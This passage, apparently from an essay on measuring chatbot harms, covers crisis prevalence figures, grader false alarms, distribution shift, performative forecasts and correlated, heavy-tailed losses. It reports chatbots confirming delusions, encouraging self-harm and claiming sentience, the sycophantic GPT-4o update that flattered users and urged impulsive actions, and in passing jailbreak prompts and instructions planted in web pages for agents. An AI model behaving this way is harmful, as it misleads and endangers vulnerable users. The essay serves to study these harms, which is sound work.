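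A stage must also last as long as the harm takes to develop. If a delusion takes three months of daily conversation to form, a two-week stage will miss it, however many people take part.

### Signs of crisis in ChatGPT conversations

Developers can search their own conversation records without waiting for reports. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of sensitive conversation.

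| Signs in conversations | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

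These figures count signs in text. They don't show how many users were ill, or how many were harmed or helped by ChatGPT. Someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan may have made the plan long before, and the chatbot's answer may lead them to call a crisis line. The figures also cover only one week. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8%.

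OpenAI separately estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of ChatGPT's replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80% in real use. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared answers to difficult conversations and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. This is moderate agreement, since two people who each labelled half the answers undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. It doesn't show how reliably anyone can recognise a suicidal or psychotic user from text.

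OpenAI does not appear to have published newer prevalence figures. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. In August, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that number by the old 0.15% to get 1.35 million people a week. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a November study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, cites the same percentage. These uses assume that the rate stayed the same even though the models and users changed. OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable.

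In October 2026 OpenAI published a report on teenagers, but its main figures measure use rather than harm. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen teen accounts and found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI says much of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active.

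### Risky replies from Claude

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked instead for conversations in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

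Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In such cases Claude might confirm a delusional belief, for example by treating everyday coincidences as proof that government agents were following the user. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 such conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

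The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Another 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. These figures come closer to measuring harm but still rely on what users typed. Sharma and colleagues think the figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

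The confidence interval for the 0.048% figure, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts only for sampling error. Grading errors could matter more. The larger model's rating was within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as a match. If moderate cases were five times as common as severe ones and the model rated a tenth of them severe, those errors alone would raise the severe count by half.

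Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. A developer who relied on complaints would miss many of these conversations because the users were pleased at the time.

### People who came to harm

Clinical records come closer to measuring harm to a person. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, researchers led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Among 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025, they found 181 that mentioned chatbots, from the records of 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the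 most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed good for their mental health.

Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which coincidentally matches OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI estimated the share of all ChatGPT users who showed signs of either condition in one week, while the Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes suggested harm over nearly three years.

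The Danish figure isn't a reliable rate of harm, and could be too low or too high. Doctors did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and only one patient in about 430 had a note that mentioned them, though surely far more had used one. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". But the researchers say the study doesn't prove causation, so some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

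Some cases never appear in a doctor's notes. Hawaii Public Radio describes a 29-year-old American who discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months and died in February 2025. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and her parents learned of the conversations only when a friend looked through her laptop months later.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said a chatbot had harmed them. All 19 treated the chatbot as sentient. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every message it had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The chatbot encouraged or helped with self-harm after about one in ten of the suicidal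 messages.

These logs show how a harmful conversation develops, but not how often one happens. If all 19 harmed users treated the chatbot as sentient, harm could still affect one in ten people who do so, or one in a million. The researchers say that the sample is not representative.

The measured rate also depends heavily on the grader. If users wrote about half the messages in the logs, the 69 confirmed suicidal messages are about 0.035% of user messages, which is below OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% of messages for ChatGPT as a whole. The 19 people in the logs were in severe distress, and at least one died by suicide, so it is very unlikely that they expressed suicidal thoughts less often than the average user. The gap more likely comes from a difference in methods. Moore and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, which meant missing more cases, while OpenAI included implicit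 signs and accepted some false alarms to catch more cases.

The same logs can test newer models. For *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), researchers replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of the users. GPT-5.4 showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. This is evidence that GPT-5.4 is safer than GPT-4o with such users, but newer models did not always do better. For example, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%). The test measures risky replies in conversations that the researchers chose because they had gone badly, so it doesn't show how many people any of these models harm.

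### When most alarms are false

The main objection to counting harms after release is that rare cases are hard to recognise, even with access to every conversation. In a footnote to its October 2025 estimates, OpenAI compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a real crisis, and a grader catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 real crises and 9,999 of the 999,900 other conversations. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged conversations, or 0.9%, would be real crises. A developer who treated the share of conversations flagged as the crisis rate would report about 1%, roughly 100 times the true rate.

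It is possible to correct for this if the grader's error rates are known. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real cases that the grader catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags (its false-alarm rate). The share it flags is then

m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the example, m is 0.010089, so θ is 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001, which is correct.

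But the developer has to know f very precisely. If the developer believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 0.0012, twelve times the true rate. If the developer believes it is 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number. The estimates are this far off because an error of a tenth of a percentage point is ten times as large as the rate being measured.

People would have to check the grader's labels on about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, and on about 380 million to bring the corrected estimate within about 10% of the true rate.

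A better method is to have experts read a random sample of the flagged conversations. The true rate is the share flagged, times the share of flags that are real, divided by the sensitivity. In the example, the experts would need to read about 11,200 flags to find 100 real cases, which is enough for a relative error of about 10%. They would also need to know the sensitivity. The grader missed ten crises among nearly 990,000 unflagged conversations, so experts reading those at random would need to read about 99,000, on average, to find one. In practice, developers test the grader on known cases, which may be more obvious than the ones it misses.

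Social media companies have faced this problem for longer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day the share of views that go to forbidden content. Pinterest samples risky-looking posts more often, has a language model label them, and reweights the results to offset the oversampling (a form of importance sampling). If 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half the positive labels wrong. The company therefore works mainly on reducing false alarms, and corrects its estimate when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share.

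Low sensitivity causes the opposite error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic judge of customer transactions that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, and the formula can't turn a count of zero into a useful estimate. The formula is also unstable for weak graders, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes, because r − f is then close to zero and small errors in the numerator become large errors in the result.

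OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the false positive or false negative rate for its 0.15% estimate. If its system caught 90% of the users it was looking for and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the true share would be 0.06%. If it flagged nobody wrongly but caught only half, the true share would be 0.3%. With 900 million weekly users, those shares would be about 500,000 and 2.7 million people.

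### Harms that would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of crises among users would include those that the chatbot did not cause. Suppose that, without the chatbot, an average of 100 in every million users would have a crisis during a given period. The number in any one million varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so it usually falls between 80 and 120. If the chatbot adds fewer than about 20 cases, the total will look like ordinary variation. It would have to add about 28 for researchers to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

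A larger population makes smaller effects visible. Among 100 million users, a background rate of 100 crises per million gives an expected 10,000 cases with a standard deviation of 100, so an excess of 200 cases, or two per million, would stand out. But this requires knowing the background rate almost exactly. If chatbot users are lonelier than other people and would have 105 crises per million even without the product, there would be 500 extra cases, and the product would appear to have caused them all. Adding more users doesn't remove this error.

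In a staged release, the developer can choose the early users at random and compare them with people still waiting for the new model, so that the two groups don't differ systematically in other ways. With 8 million people in each group and a background rate of 100 crises per million people, each group would have about 800 crises. A difference of fewer than about 80 could be chance, so the comparison would reveal an effect of ten per million but not one per million. The developer would also need medical information about both groups, which developers don't normally have.

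The limits of counting harms after release are clearest for suicide. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the Wall Street Journal linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting in 2025 to long conversations with ChatGPT. If users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate of one in 10,000 each year, there would be 90,000 suicides a year among 900 million users, and that total would vary by about 600 in either direction by chance. Comparing totals therefore could not detect seven additional deaths, or even several hundred.

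Investigators therefore have to examine individual cases. They have an advantage over drug regulators because a transcript shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, including whether it discouraged a suicidal user or helped with a plan. But the transcript can't show what that person would have done otherwise. Even a delusion about the chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. Moore and colleagues point out that a 1919 psychiatric work described patients who believed that a machine with invisible wires was influencing them. Some of today's patients might have formed a delusion about something else if they had never used a chatbot.

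### Collecting reports

Dai and colleagues propose a public reporting system for AI, modelled partly on VAERS. People who use or are affected by a particular system would report problems to an administrator, such as the developer, a hospital that uses the system, or an independent organisation. The administrator would decide in advance what pattern of reports would trigger action, such as withdrawing a model version, and then combine the reports over time. The reports could reveal problems that a grader searching for known signs would miss.

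Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news. It records the study of 19 Stanford participants as one incident (*Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*) and the study of 54,000 Danish patients as another (*AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, 2026). According to the monitor's AI-generated note on the Danish study, chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health, but the Danish researchers say they did not show causation.

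Counts of user reports have problems too. If publicity raises the share of cases that people report from 10% to 30%, reports triple even if the number of cases stays the same. Østergaard attributes part of the rise in Danish notes about chatbots to greater awareness among staff. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and the measured share of views that went to forbidden content. Reports are therefore more useful for discovering new kinds of harm than for estimating their rates.

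Outsiders would learn more if developers shared their records. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames company secrecy for much of the current ignorance. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers and health authorities anonymised data on harmful conversations, including borderline cases that might reveal early warning signs.

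### Legal duties to report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the law is aimed mainly at catastrophes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Separate suicides that a chatbot contributed to would probably fall outside the reporting duty, even if there were many.

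The reports won't be available to the public either. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The European Union's AI Act covers individual harms more directly. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in employment or education, to report such incidents. The European Commission published draft guidance on this duty when it was due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital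 Omnibus on AI has been published*. Another article requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

Under Article 73, the provider must report an incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. Causation is easier to judge when a medical device gives the wrong dose than when a user with a history of depression dies after months of conversation. The provider usually holds the only complete record of that conversation, but often doesn't know that the user has died.

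## Whether future users will resemble the sampled ones

Trials, replays and counts of harm after release all use past users and conversations to forecast future ones. The forecast fails if future users or conversations differ from past ones, which statisticians call distribution shift.

A chatbot's user population can change because different people start using it, the product gains new abilities, long use changes people, or attackers adapt to its defences. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, among users whose names suggested a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI's usage figures also show that by June 2026, more than half of active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, so a trial that recruited only English speakers would leave out the majority.

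When AI systems gain new abilities, users make requests that no earlier sample contains. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about creating, analysing or finding images and other media grew to 7.8% of the total after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Individual users' behaviour also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. If the risk per message is small and stays the same, a user who sends 50% more messages faces about one and a half times the original daily risk.

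Different groups of users also ask for noticeably different things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small models on English prompts from some WildChat users and tested them on prompts from others. They compared each model with one trained on prompts from the same kind of users as the test prompts. When the training and test users differed in how early they had joined or how much they used the service, the mismatched model lost 88% of the comparisons on average. A large general-purpose model would probably be affected less by such a mismatch, since it learns from far more varied text.

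### The same risks in a different mix

The overall rate of harm can rise even if nobody's risk does. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in a million ordinary users and 200 in a million heavy users, and heavy users grow from 1% to 3% of all users. The table shows how the overall rate changes.

| Group | Harm per million in the group | Cases per million users when 1% are heavy users | Cases per million users when 3% are heavy users |
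|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Heaviest users | 200 | 2 | 6 |
| Everyone | | about 3 | about 7 |

Among 900 million users, that is an increase from about 2,700 cases to 6,300. A developer who compared only the totals might blame a new model. The change in the mix of users can also hide an improvement. If a safer model halved the risk in both groups while the heavy group grew to 3%, the overall rate would still rise from 3 to about 3.5 per million.

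Emotional use of chatbots seems to be concentrated in a small group. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Their main analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to it aloud. Even among these users, most triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

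These signs aren't harms, and the data are from late 2024. But if the risk of dependence rises with emotional use, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain very few of the people most at risk, since the top tenth of a group of heavy users is probably a tiny share of all users.

The researchers also found that voice conversations triggered most classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But in the month-long trial with the MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the chatbot's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. The gap on the platform is therefore probably due more to who chooses voice, and for what, than to voice itself. A developer who assumed everyone would behave like current voice users could badly overestimate how much emotional use would follow from making voice the default.

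### Correcting for a known change of mix

If developers know how the mix will change, they can correct the forecast by reweighting, which means measuring the rate in each group and then averaging the rates according to each group's expected share of future users:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Here r is the measured rate in a group and w is that group's expected share.

Suppose 10,000 people test a new chatbot feature, and 1% of them are heavy users. 2% of ordinary users and 30% of heavy users act on the chatbot's suggestions, so the overall rate is 2.28%. If heavy users will make up 3% of the population, the forecast is 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 30%, or 2.84%. Its standard error rises from 0.15 to 0.19 percentage points, because the 100 heavy users in the test now get three times as much weight.

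The same method corrects an unrepresentative sample. If volunteers are keener than average and 10% of them are heavy users, compared with 1% of all users, the raw rate would be 4.8%. Reweighting to the true share lowers it to 2.28%.

Reweighting works only if the sample contains enough people from each group. It can't supply data on people who use a feature that didn't exist during the test. A developer could simulate such users, but simulated users tend to be too cooperative. Reweighting also helps little with rare harms. If none of the 100 heavy users in the test came to serious harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on that group's rate. If heavy users make up 3% of the population, they alone could contribute up to 900 cases per million users, compared with a true total of about 7 in the earlier example.

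The rates within each group must also stay the same, which is harder to check. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott studied 111 randomised trials of the Opower energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million American households. He used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high. One reason was that electricity companies in more environmentalist areas tended to join first, and their customers responded more strongly. Early chatbot users may similarly differ in unrecorded ways from later users of the same age, sex and country.

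Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in conversations with Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, and personal topics with a high rate of such conversations became more common. But the rate also rose within those topics, so reweighting by topic would have predicted only part of the increase. The cause is uncertain. Newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The mix of users who rate conversations may also have changed, for example because fewer users had basic errors to complain about.

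### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's release and withdrawal of a GPT-4o update show how a test can be right about users' first reactions and still miss a serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

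Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. A small share of users tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI had to choose between the positive test results and the expert testers' impressions, and it released the update.

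The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test correctly predicted short-term approval, at least among the people who took part. It did not measure whether the model's answers were honest or how weeks of flattery would affect a user. Ten times as many participants would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of approval, but no information about honesty or long-term effects. Replaying past conversations might have revealed the flattery, which is visible in single answers, but only if somebody had asked a grader to look for it.

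Ratings are a poor substitute for such measurements because users may not notice the harm. In the data Sharma and colleagues studied, users gave more approval than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and much less to those in which they had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, often with regret.

The population had changed as well. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve.

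OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some releases early. Volunteers could help find problems, but they are probably more enthusiastic than most users, so their reactions would need reweighting before they could support a forecast.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

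A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it and change the outcome. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea to work on economic forecasting that began in 1928.

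AI developers usually hope for the opposite effect, since a forecast of harm should lead them to prevent it. Suppose a failure would occur in 10 of every 100,000 conversations if the developer did nothing. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the forecast θ, so the actual rate is 10 − 0.5θ. A forecast of 10 lowers the rate to 5. If the developer then forecasts 5 and relaxes the safeguards, the rate rises to 7.5. A forecast of 7.5 leads to a rate of 6.25, and repeated forecasts settle at about 6.67, where the forecast equals the actual rate.

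Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. Let D(θ) be the population that results when people act on the forecasting rule θ, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the rule's error on a case Z. A rule θ* is stable if

θ* = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ*)

Once people have acted on a stable rule, no other rule would better predict the resulting population, D(θ*), which stays fixed in this comparison. A stable forecast is accurate, but the failure rate it predicts, such as 6.67 per 100,000 conversations, may still be far too high.

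Repeated forecasting converges to a stable point if the population doesn't react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by ε, the most the population can shift per unit of change in the rule. They prove that repeated forecasting converges if ε is below γ/β, where γ and β describe the shape of the error function. For a simple average with squared errors, this limit is 1. In the example, ε is 0.5, so each round halves the distance to the stable point. If the developer reacted twice as strongly, the actual rate would be 10 − θ, and the forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 forever.

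Some situations have no stable point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. A decision to release a model can work the same way. A forecast of serious harm stops the release, so the harm never happens, while a forecast of no harm allows the harm to happen. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect a population, a single stable model may not exist or may be extremely hard to compute.

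This also makes forecasts harder to score. If a developer withdraws or retrains a model because of an unfavorable forecast, nobody learns what the original model would have done in use. A developer that checks forecasts only for models it released unchanged will leave out the forecasts that most affected its decisions.

### Attackers who adapt

Attackers deliberately change their behaviour in response to a system's defences. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction. In this case, each person picks the change whose benefit most exceeds the effort or expense of making it. A loan applicant might open or close credit accounts to look more creditworthy. Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot can reword the request until it works.

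Suppose 99% of the attacks in a developer's sample use a method that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and 1% use a method that succeeds once in 20. The average success rate is about 0.15%. If attackers share information and all switch to the better method, the rate rises to 5%, more than 30 times the forecast, although the model hasn't changed.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem because the attackers choose the weights. A safer forecast would use the success rate of the most effective known attack rather than the average, but it would still omit attacks not yet invented. The developer can also make adaptation harder, for example by suspending accounts after repeated attempts. In Perdomo and colleagues' model, people change less when changing is harder, which makes repeated re-estimation more likely to converge.

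### Whether recent data are enough

Defenders of sampling reply that developers can contain most of the drift by using recent data and updating their estimates often. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) provide evidence for this in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. They tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents and answering medical questions, and measured how well a model's earlier scores predicted its next one. Errors grew smoothly with the age of the score, and very large errors became more common. On a separate coding benchmark, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the evaluation was twelve months old instead of one.

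Forecasting from only the most recent score, instead of the average of all past scores, cut the error by about a third for yearly data and a fifth for monthly data. Methods that also modelled the trend did even better on the monthly data. These results concern correct answers to dated questions, so they provide little direct evidence about how fast rates of misbehaviour or harm change among users. But they show that pooling several years of data to get a larger sample can make a forecast worse.

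The OpenAI replay study also supports the reply, since changed conversations caused less error than the imperfect test environment did. But *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared its GPT-5.4 forecasts only with conversations from the second and third weeks after release, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts would have been six months later. The researchers also warn that the results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in model capabilities.

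The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows that frequent checks can work when a problem is common and quickly visible. For rare harms, recent data contain too few cases. Suppose a developer grades a million conversations every week. A failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations will appear about 350 times, enough to update its estimated rate weekly. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations will appear about once a week, so collecting 100 cases will take nearly two years. By then the oldest cases will come from a different mix of users, and probably from models no longer in use.

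A developer could directly test how quickly forecasts lose accuracy by keeping the model fixed and changing only the age of the conversations. It would replay random conversations from one, three, six and twelve months earlier with its current model and have the same grader count the failures. Comparing each failure rate with the model's rate in current use would show how the error grows with age. Breaking the results down by type of user would also show whether failure rates within groups stay constant, as reweighting requires.

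Replaying WildChat's old conversations gave less accurate forecasts than replaying recent private ones, which provides one rough data point for such a test. However, WildChat's users also differed from ChatGPT's in ways unrelated to the age of the conversations. A proper test would need old conversations from the same service, which developers may not keep. Sharma and colleagues studied rated conversations partly because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

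Developers would also have to publish forecasts before major new features appear and score them for at least a year afterwards. If errors stayed close to their initial size after such releases, this would be strong evidence that regular re-estimation is enough for common kinds of misbehaviour. For the rarest harms, a single developer would probably record too few cases to tell, so several would have to pool their counts using the same definitions.

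## Whether harms strike independently, and how large they can be

A forecast can be wrong even if future users are exactly like the sampled ones. The usual margins of error assume that one person's harm doesn't make another's more likely, and that no single event is large enough to dominate the total. One faulty model serving 100 million people could violate both assumptions.

### What correlation does to an average

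Suppose each user's outcome has a standard deviation of s, and the outcomes of any two users have a correlation of r. The variance of the average over n users is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the correlation r between users is zero, the variance of the average over n users is s²/n, where s² is the variance for a single user. This shrinks towards zero as n grows. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below rs², however many users there are. With a correlation of 0.01, a million users give no more precision than 100 independent ones.

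Even a tiny correlation between users' risks matters when a product has many users. For example, a chatbot could seriously harm an average of 100 people a year because each of its 100 million users runs a separate one-in-a-million annual risk, or because a faulty update harms 10,000 people once every 100 years on average.

| | Separate risks | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed per year | 100 | 100 |
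| Standard deviation | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that a year passes without harm | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance that ten years pass without harm | practically zero | 90% |

In the faulty-update case, the correlation between any two users is only about 0.0001, which is too small to notice by comparing pairs of users. But across 100 million people, it makes the standard deviation of the number harmed about 100 times as large as it would be if the harms were independent.

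It also makes a clean record seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. After ten years without harm, the developer has a billion user-years of data, and the rule of three puts the risk below 3 in a billion per user per year. The true risk is one in a million, more than 300 times higher. The developer has only ten independent trials, one for each year. With 95% confidence, they show only that a faulty update comes in fewer than 26% of years.

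### One model for everyone

When 1,000 doctors each give bad advice now and then, their mistakes mostly fall on different days and concern different things, but one fault in a model used by 1,000 clinics can affect all their patients. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with office workers, who also fall for fraudulent emails but can't all be changed at once by a single update.

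OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a documented case of one change affecting many users at once, since it reached the whole service within about a day. In a larger example from ordinary software, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

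Businesses that use AI also depend on a few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for models that businesses build on. Spreading users across suppliers helps only moderately. If three companies each served a third of the users in the faulty-update case, and their faults were independent, the standard deviation would fall from about 1,000 to about 575. It would fall less if the models had learned the same mistakes from the same data.

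Trout and colleagues give reasons to think the danger is smaller than the market shares suggest. Each company runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI applications keep a second supplier ready. A second supplier protects them well against an outage, which everybody notices, but does little when a model keeps working and gives subtly bad advice, because the developers don't know to switch.

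A common cause can make harms easier to find in testing. If an update will harm 10,000 of 100 million users, or one in 10,000, a trial with 30,000 people has a 95% chance of including a case, provided the harm appears during the trial. For a one-in-a-million risk, the same chance requires 3 million people. The rare event in the faulty-update case is the bad update, and a developer can test every update.

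Testing an update doesn't help if the trigger comes later from outside. Someone might publish a prompt that gets past the safeguards of every major model, or plant instructions in web pages that AI agents read, follow and pass on to other agents. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss.

### When the worst events make up most of the total

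A common cause is more dangerous when the size of the harm has no natural limit. Losses follow a power law if the chance of exceeding some size x falls in proportion to a power of x:

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

Here m is the smallest loss and a is the exponent. The average loss is m × a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise. A fraction q of events exceed m × q^(−1/a), and the average among them is a/(a − 1) times that threshold, so their share of the total loss is

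q^(1 − 1/a)

The table applies these formulas to losses of at least $1 million.

| Exponent | Average loss | Share of the total from the worst 1% of events | How much rarer a tenfold larger loss is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 10% | 100 times |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 22% | 32 times |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 66% | 13 times |

Nobody has enough data to say which exponent, if any, fits losses from AI. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. In the best-known case from 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, saying that false claims in Google's AI search results had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have since filed suits over deaths.

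These are selected cases, and the largest loss tends to grow simply because there are more incidents. *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (IT-Online, 2026), an article on a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, cites MIT AI Risk Initiative counts of 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. With an exponent of 1.1, that increase alone would more than double the typical size of the year's largest loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the same two years, though they consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions. Total losses can rise while the rate falls if the rare events that remain are much larger.

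### Taleb's objection to sample averages

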